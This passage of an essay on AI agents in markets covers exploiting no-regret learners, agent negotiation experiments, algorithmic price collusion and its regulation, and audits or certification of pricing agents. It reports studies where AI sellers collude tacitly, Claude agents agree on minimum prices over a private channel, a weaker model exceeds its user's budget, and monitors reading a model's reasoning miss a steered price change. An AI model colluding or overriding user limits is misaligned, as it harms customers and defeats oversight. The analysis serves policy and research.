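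The program still has no regret in the technical sense, because it gains nothing overall from its $50 days and would also have gained nothing by never bidding on them. A person might stop bidding as soon as the price jumped, but Braverman and colleagues point out that a bidder who doesn't know the seller's plan can't tell whether the high price is permanent.

The buyer can protect itself by using a program that also compares its results with what it would have earned by acting as if the item were worth less. The comparison would show that, on $50 days, the program would have earned more by stopping when it stopped on $25 days. Against such a program, the seller can earn no more in the long run than by charging the best fixed price. Refusing to bid more than the item is worth gives the buyer only partial protection. The seller can accept only bids of $50 for the first 200 days, then accept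 $25 as well, and charge the buyer its bid whenever it wins. This earns the seller about $29 a day, because on $100 days the program keeps bidding $50, which worked early on.

Some real bidders may be open to this kind of exploitation. Braverman and colleagues cite a study of advertisers on the search engine Bing whose bids mostly looked like no-regret learning. But their result covers only a seller with one buyer. With several buyers, a seller who gives the item away carelessly could send it to someone who values it less, and they left open how much the seller could extract in that case.

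### Which learners are safe?

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, asked how much a strategist can gain from a learner in any two-player game. They measured this against the Stackelberg value, the most a player can earn by publicly committing to a strategy and letting the other respond. Here is a version of their main example, with the strategist's payoff first in each pair:

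| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strategist plays Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Strategist plays Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The strategist would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But a learner who expects Bottom will play Middle, and the strategist's Stackelberg value is 0.

Suppose they play 1,000 rounds and the strategist plays Top for the first 500. A mean-based learner soon settles on Left, which builds up a total of 50, while the total for Middle falls to −500. The strategist then switches to Bottom. Left loses its lead within 50 rounds, and Middle needs the remaining 450 to climb back to 0. In the meantime the learner plays Right, because its total of 0 is the highest. The strategist therefore earns 2 a round for about 450 rounds, or roughly 900. The learner earns about nothing, though it could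 have earned 1 a round by playing Middle in those 450 rounds.

A no-swap-regret learner would avoid this loss, because it checks whether it should have played Middle each time it played Right. Deng and colleagues proved that a strategist can't earn more than the Stackelberg value against such a learner in the long run. The same limit holds against any no-regret learner if the learner has only two actions or if one player's gain is always the other's loss.

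Even with this protection, a strategist keeps the advantage of committing first under mild conditions, because it can get very close to the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) adds that the protection can take a very long time to arrive, and that no-swap-regret is not enough in games with private information, such as a buyer's changing values.

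### Project Deal

Boston's families faced a published rule that the city could replace, but many trades have no such rule and the parties haggle. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured what a stronger agent is worth in such trades. In December 2025, Claude agents spent a week buying and selling belongings for 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade and how, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents haggled in ordinary language on the office messaging system, and nobody could intervene once trading began.

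Four copies of the market ran in parallel. In two, every agent used Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then exchanged the goods.

In the mixed markets, people closed 2.07 more deals on average when Opus represented them than when Haiku did. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are large because the median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same buyer and seller both times. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on its results.

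People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Participants also ranked their results from all four markets, and of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus results higher and 11 the Haiku results. This sample is too small to show that people can't tell the difference. Even if 65% of all users preferred what Opus got them, a test on 28 people would fail to detect that preference more than half the time.

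The participants were volunteers from one office trading with colleagues, so they may have cared less about money than strangers would. Anthropic also notes that the price differences could be overstated if Opus was better at finding good opportunities. Every agent was a Claude model, so the experiment can't show whether a stronger model also wins against another company's model.

Results from simulations are mixed. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had older models haggle over cars, electronics and houses. Weaker sellers got 7% to 14% less, and weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more, than in deals where DeepSeek-R1 played both sides. The weakest models also failed to follow their instructions, with Qwen2.5-7B going over its user's budget in about 12% of cases.

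Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Stronger models wasted less of the available profit. The weakest group accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, and the strongest group never did. But the stronger model did not always get the larger share. When selling to other companies' models, Alibaba's strongest Qwen model kept 27% of the profit, the lowest share of any seller in those pairings. Anthropic's result may therefore hold among one company's models but not between models from different companies.

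### Would equal agents solve the problem?

One remedy is to give everyone an equally good agent, but this is hard to do. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions proposals for a basic agent service for all, and for credentials that let an agent deal only with others of similar ability. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Agentic Inequality* that people with the same model can still differ in how many copies they can afford to run, which databases and tools those copies can reach, and how well they can direct them. A large firm could keep its advantage in all three.

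Even equally skilled agents would have different effects in different institutions. In school choice, they can remove the advantage that strategic families have over others. In the table of school places, when all three families are strategic, the Boston mechanism gives the same result as deferred acceptance, and Nora gets her place at B.

When school places are assigned with lotteries, equally skilled agents might make the Boston mechanism better for students than deferred acceptance. Suppose three students all prefer A to B and B to C. Two of them value A at 10, B at 2 and C at nothing, and the third values A at 10, B at 8 and C at nothing. Under deferred acceptance, each student has a one-in-three chance of each school, so the expected values are 4, 4 and 6. Under the Boston mechanism, the third student's agent would rank B first and get it for certain. The other two would then each have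 an even chance of A, so the expected values would rise to 5, 5 and 8. According to Babaioff and colleagues, Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues proved in 2011 that all students can gain like this if they prefer the schools in the same order and are all strategic.

Equally skilled agents could also settle on a bad equilibrium. *A Note on the Strategic Vulnerability of the Boston Mechanism* (2025) considers 1,000 students and 1,000 schools with random preferences. The average student gets her 7th choice if everyone is honest, but only her 145th in one equilibrium. Boston's data suggest that this danger is small there, because children tend to have priority at the schools they want, such as those nearby. Still, deferred acceptance keeps strategic skill from giving some families an advantage, without requiring every family to have an agent, so it is the safer choice for a city that can't guarantee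 equal access to agents.

In bargaining, giving both sides the same agent doesn't guarantee an equal split. Liang and Xu had models negotiate against copies of themselves, and buyers got an average of 40% of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. If everyone used one company's agent, the choice of company could therefore favour buyers or sellers. The instructions mattered even more. The level of patience set in each side's prompt accounted for 90% of the explained variation in shares, so users with identical models could still get very different deals.

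Offering a new AI agent to both sides can even hurt one of them when neither uses it. *The Poisoned Apple Effect* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) simulates a regulator who chooses bargaining rules to make the outcome as fair as possible. In its example, Alice and Bob start with payoffs of 0.49 and 0.50. Alice then releases a new agent that both may use. Under the existing rules she would use it and the outcome would become less fair, so the regulator switches to rules under which neither side uses it. Alice now gets 0.52 and Bob gets 0.46. The effect depends on the regulator considering only fairness and being able to rewrite the rules after each release, and few real regulators are like that.

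When sellers compete repeatedly on price, customers may pay more if the sellers are evenly matched. In the experiments described earlier, two equally patient sellers charged more than a patient seller paired with a short-sighted one. Unequal ability did not help customers in the same way. When Keppo and colleagues paired a larger model with a smaller one, the larger set a high price and the smaller followed. Mixing different companies' models didn't reliably lower prices in Lee's markets either, although it did affect which seller profited. Making every seller's agent equally good would therefore affect which sellers get the extra profit, but would not return it to customers. Giving customers their own agents might not help much either. The simulated customers in these markets already compare every seller's price before they buy, so an agent that only compared prices would add nothing.

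## Which market rules and laws would hold up?

A rule change might stop sellers from overcharging even if equally good agents don't, provided it removes the ability the sellers are exploiting. Stock exchanges offer a precedent. Machines replaced most human traders there about twenty years ago, and speed became extremely valuable.

### The race to trade first

Exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Suppose a dealer is offering a share at £10.00 when prices in Chicago jump, and everyone sees at the same instant that the share is now worth £10.02. The dealer sends a message to cancel the offer, while ten other firms send orders to buy at the old price. If all eleven are equally fast, the dealer's message arrives first only one time in eleven. Otherwise another firm makes 2p a share from news that everybody had. Dealers cover these losses by offering all investors slightly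 worse prices, and every firm has a reason to keep buying faster equipment.

*Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill, 2021) measured these races on the London Stock Exchange. Ordinary trading records show only the winners, so the study used nine weeks of messages from 2015 that included failed attempts to buy or cancel. Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had about one race a minute, and the winner typically beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The races made up about 22% of trading volume, and six firms won 82% of them.

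The average race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races cost investors about 50p on every £10,000 traded, which would come to around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

Their preferred remedy is the frequent batch auction. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, say a tenth of a second, and then fills them all at a single price. In the example, this usually gives the dealer time to cancel. If the offer is still there when the interval ends, the ten firms have to outbid one another, which pushes the price to about £10.02. Being a millionth of a second faster is then almost worthless. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut the amount investors pay for immediate trades by 17%.

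High-frequency traders have disputed that there is a problem, and one of their lobbyists called widespread latency arbitrage, the technical name for these races, a myth. That claim is hard to defend when races account for a fifth of trading. A better objection is that batches make hedging harder. A trader who buys a share in one market and sells a related contract in another wants both trades to happen together, which is difficult if only one market trades in batches. Exchanges also have a reason to resist batches, because they sell the fast data feeds and the space beside their computers that racing firms need.

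Batch auctions remove the advantage of speed but don't limit participants' other abilities. At ten auctions a second, a London trading day would have about 306,000 auctions, so the 850,000 periods that Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners needed to learn to collude would pass in less than three days.

Limiting how often shops and petrol stations can change their prices would not do much to prevent collusion either. Even if each price had to stay fixed for a whole day, if one of the two petrol stations undercut the other, it would still lose more in the price war that followed than it had gained. At an interest rate of 5%, each price would have to stay fixed for about 14 years before undercutting became profitable.

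### Honesty in large markets

A single price for everyone has another advantage when there are many traders. Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish call a mechanism "strategy-proof in the large" if the amount a participant can gain by lying shrinks towards zero as the market grows. The definition assumes that each participant is small and sees the others' reports as independent draws from some distribution. This guarantee is weaker than ordinary strategy-proofness, but many more mechanisms meet it.

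Suppose a government sells 100 identical permits. Firms want 150 in total, valued at $1, $2, $3 and so on up to $150, and all winners pay the highest losing bid. If every firm bids its true values, the price is $50. A firm that wants three permits, which it values at $150, $149 and $51, can lower the price to $49 by not bidding for the third. This gains it just $1, and it would gain even less with more bidders. If winners paid their own bids instead, a firm that valued a permit at $150 would have a strong reason to bid far less, however many others took part.

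Now suppose one AI system bids for half the demand, the permits with even-numbered values, and maximises its clients' combined gain. It can bid nothing for permits worth $70 or less to its clients. The price falls to $29, and the government's revenue drops from $5,000 to $2,900. The clients are $730 better off in total, even though they give up ten permits they would have won.

If each copy of the system bid only for its own client, every bidder would still be small and the guarantee would hold. It fails when the copies act together, because the market then has one very large bidder, which an organiser would not notice by counting only the names on the bids.

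### The missing agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Schwartz (2026) explains in *Anticompetitive Interdependence in "Gullible" Pricing Algorithms* that tacit collusion does not violate it. The Claude agents that settled on minimum prices over a private channel made something like an agreement, but the Q-learners and most of the language-model sellers did not.

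European law is worded more broadly. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty also prohibits "concerted practices", in which competitors knowingly cooperate without a formal agreement. But EU courts allow each firm to adapt to what its rivals do, so purely tacit collusion is generally lawful there too. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm is responsible for its pricing algorithm much as it is for an employee. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority fined a poster seller in 2016 for using pricing software to carry out an agreement with a rival Amazon seller. That case was straightforward because people had made the agreement themselves.

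The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has sued under a separate law, which lets it prohibit "unfair methods of competition" even where there is no agreement. According to Schwartz, the FTC alleges that an Amazon program called Project Nessie predicted when other shops' software would follow a price rise, raised Amazon's price at those times, and kept it high if the others followed. According to the complaint, this earned Amazon over $1 billion in extra profit. In September 2024, a judge refused to dismiss the claim.

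The other shops did not need sophisticated software for this to work. Schwartz describes two Amazon booksellers whose programs each set a price by multiplying the other's, one by 0.9983 and the other by 1.270589, so every round of updates raised both prices by about 27%. The price of a book about flies reached $24 million. Programs that follow a rival's price more sensibly are common, and a seller who understands them can lead them to a high price without their owners' knowledge.

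### California, New York and RealPage

Three recent US measures deal directly with pricing software. Two concern rents, largely because of RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords across the country.

| | Main restriction | Must someone prove an agreement? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 325 | No use of shared pricing algorithms in a conspiracy, and no coercing others to adopt their prices | Yes, except for coercion | In force since January 2026 |
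| New York's rent law | Landlords may not base rents on software that performs a "coordinating function" | No | A judge has temporarily blocked this provision |
| RealPage's settlement with the US government | No use of competing landlords' private data to recommend rents | No | RealPage must comply |

California's law covers every industry. It applies to any pricing method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data, according to Lathrop GPM's *California Amends Cartwright Act to Prohibit Common Pricing Algorithms*. Two rivals who showed the same language model each other's prices and asked it what to charge might well fit that definition. But they would break the law only if they had also conspired or if someone had coerced them. A California Assembly analysis describes a much broader earlier draft, which would have prohibited a firm from using a shared algorithm if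 the firm knew, or should have known, that others were using it for similar products.

Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* suggests that the final version of the law may prohibit little that was not already illegal. The law may have a bigger effect on how lawsuits begin. According to the California Legislature's analysis, a complaint need only make a conspiracy plausible, without presenting facts that tend to rule out independent action. This helps customers who can see only prices, though they would still have to prove the conspiracy later. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *California’s Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026) that it is unclear whether federal courts will apply the easier standard.

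New York went further, but only for housing. Its law took effect in December 2025 and was the first state ban of its kind, according to Multifamily Dive. Whether the central provision applies depends on what the software does, so the state wouldn't need to show that landlords had talked to each other. RealPage sued, and on 29 September 2026 a federal judge blocked that provision while the case continues. Devlin (2026), in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, explains that the judge treated a program's rent recommendations as commercial speech, which the US Constitution partly protects. The state must therefore show a reasonable fit between the restriction and its purpose. The judge called the decision a "close call". New York asked the court to reconsider, and RealPage opposed the request in October, Law360 reports in *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software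 Law*.

The federal settlement restricts the data that RealPage's software can use. The US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) sets out the main terms:

- When the software recommends a rent, it may use the landlord's own records and public information, but generally not competitors' private data.
- Private data used to train the software must be at least 12 months old and must not come from current leases.
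- RealPage may not stop landlords from rejecting a recommendation, and any limit on rent cuts must match the limit on rent rises.
- A monitor will check compliance for three years.

In theory, the first of these terms weakens collusion by making cheating harder to notice. A landlord who quietly offers a discount is less likely to be caught if the discount doesn't affect the next recommendation a competitor receives. But advertised rents remain available, and the language-model sellers that kept prices high had little information beyond their rivals' prices. Neither the settlement nor California's law stops a landlord's own program from reading advertised rents and learning not to undercut them. The law firm Taft tells landlords in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* that they can carry on mostly as before.

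RealPage paid no damages under this federal settlement and did not admit wrongdoing (Rico, 2025). *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in a separate suit by renters against RealPage and about 50 large landlords. It is unclear whether the court's approval of the federal settlement is final. *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (MLex, 2026) reported the approval in May, but its summary calls the approval preliminary. RealPage agreed to follow the terms in the meantime, so the difference has little practical effect.

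### Would broad rules deter useful software?

Schwartz opposes extending antitrust law to cover simple price-copying programs. Pricing software can respond at once to a shortage or a fall in demand, which keeps prices closer to what the market can bear and reduces waste. Many firms already depend on it. In one study Schwartz cites, about a third of the apartments had algorithmic pricing. A ban on reading rivals' prices would also stop a shop from matching a competitor's discount, which competition is supposed to encourage.

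This is a strong argument against general bans, but a weaker one against narrow rules like those in the RealPage settlement. Landlords can still use software that predicts demand from their own records, and renters don't seem to lose anything when the software can't use competitors' private leases.

Schwartz would instead give firms a duty of care to keep their pricing programs from being unreasonably easy for rivals to lead. A shop whose software followed any rival to any price could be liable for the result, even if it did not intend to collude. The duty would have made Project Nessie less profitable, but it would also push firms towards programs that are better at strategy, and those programs might not compete harder. In Lee's experiments, DeepSeek sellers profited by undercutting Gemini, but customers still overpaid.

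### Auditing for regret

Jason Hartline and colleagues have proposed a test for collusion that doesn't require proof of agreement or intent. A regulator uses a seller's pricing records to check whether the seller met a standard close to no-swap-regret, which means that it could not have earned more by consistently replacing one price with another.

If both petrol stations charge the high price for a month, each earns 50 a day when it could have earned 90 by undercutting the other, so both fail the test. The calculation deliberately leaves out the price war that might have followed, because the fear of a price war may be what keeps the prices high.

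The test would also catch the shop that set its price at 100 or 49 by coin toss while its rival learned to charge 99. When the shop charged 100, it sold nothing, although a price of 98 would have won the sale. The rival would pass, since 99 was its best price. The test would thus identify which shop was responsible, even though neither had threatened the other.

A regulator needs only records for this, whereas Tran and Yu's forced price cuts require a copy of the market. But the records have to show how customers respond to different prices, which they can't do if the seller never changes its price. Hartline and colleagues' first version required sellers to try every price now and then. A later version drops this requirement and assumes the worst about anything the data don't settle, so a seller whose prices vary too little may fail even if it is innocent.

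Sellers can also cheat by exaggerating their costs. In Calvano and colleagues' market, where each unit costs 1.00, two sellers who both charged 1.80 would fail an audit that used their true costs. But if they convinced the regulator that each unit cost them 1.38, charging 1.80 would look like each seller's best response to the other's price of 1.80. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest accepting only costs that are reasonable for the industry. That should work better for petrol, whose wholesale price is public, than for software or hotel rooms.

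Another difficulty is that honest firms sometimes give up profit today for profit later. A new café might charge very little in its first month to attract regulars. Its records would show high regret, and the regulator would have to decide whether to believe the café's explanation.

### Certifying agents before they set prices

An audit finds collusion only after customers have paid inflated prices. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, by Riemer, Tosato and colleagues, argues that AI models should have to pass a behavioural test before anyone may use them to make market decisions. In experiments with agents based on reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, a simple instruction to maximise profit led to substantial tacit collusion. Instructions meant to deter collusion made little difference or raised prices further.

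Keppo and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-5-mini, whose sellers cut their prices almost to cost when told to avoid collusion. The effect of an instruction seems to depend on the model, which is a reason to test models instead of relying on their owners' instructions.

Riemer and colleagues also checked whether a regulator could rely on a model's written reasoning. They found a steering vector, an adjustment to the model's internal activity, that raised or lowered the prices it set. Seven language models read the reasoning for signs of collusion, but their ratings had almost no correlation with the strength of the adjustment (0.025, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Riemer and colleagues conclude that testing behaviour is the only option left. But their experiment doesn't rule out measuring the model's internal activity. Because adjusting that activity changed the model's prices, measuring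 it might reveal something that the written reasoning does not.

They admit that an adequate test will be difficult to design. Bichler and colleagues' experiments showed that prices depend heavily on how a model is connected to the market, so a certificate for the model alone would mean little. It would also have to cover the model's instructions, the data it sees and how often it changes its price. The competitors matter too, because some of Tran and Yu's models punished price cuts only when they faced copies of themselves. If several sellers can use the same model, ten approved models can form 55 different two-seller markets and 715 four-seller markets, and different prompts would add more cases.

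The RealPage case already includes a more modest kind of certification. The US Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge, a large landlord, requires the company to get a certificate from most vendors other than RealPage before using their rent software. The vendor must confirm that the product follows rules on matters such as private data and price floors. Compliance with these rules is much easier to check than how a model will behave against an unknown rival, but certifying it also prevents less.

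### Registering agents

Hadfield and Koh ask what legal infrastructure would give AI agents an incentive to behave well. One candidate is a register that links every agent to a person or company. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to make identity checks cheaper, so the checks might become practical in markets where they were once too expensive.

Registration is the most direct answer to false names. Farah won two items worth 6 to her together by bidding 10 for each from separate accounts, and paid nothing. If the organiser knew both accounts were hers, it would treat them as one bidder and charge her the 10 that her rival lost, so she would have no reason to try. She could still pay a friend to lend a name, but she would again depend on a partner who might break the agreement or report it.

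A register of owners would not help when the participants are all real but one AI system acts for many of them. Voter registration, for example, does not stop one system from advising 10,000 voters. The register would also have to record which system acts for each participant. The organiser of the permit sale could then see that one system was bidding for clients who made up half the demand, and could limit its share or require it to handle each client's bids separately.

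But publishing this information could make collusion easier. Sellers who could look up which model each rival uses would have some of the advantage that agents get from reading each other's source code. It would be safer to show the register only to organisers and regulators.
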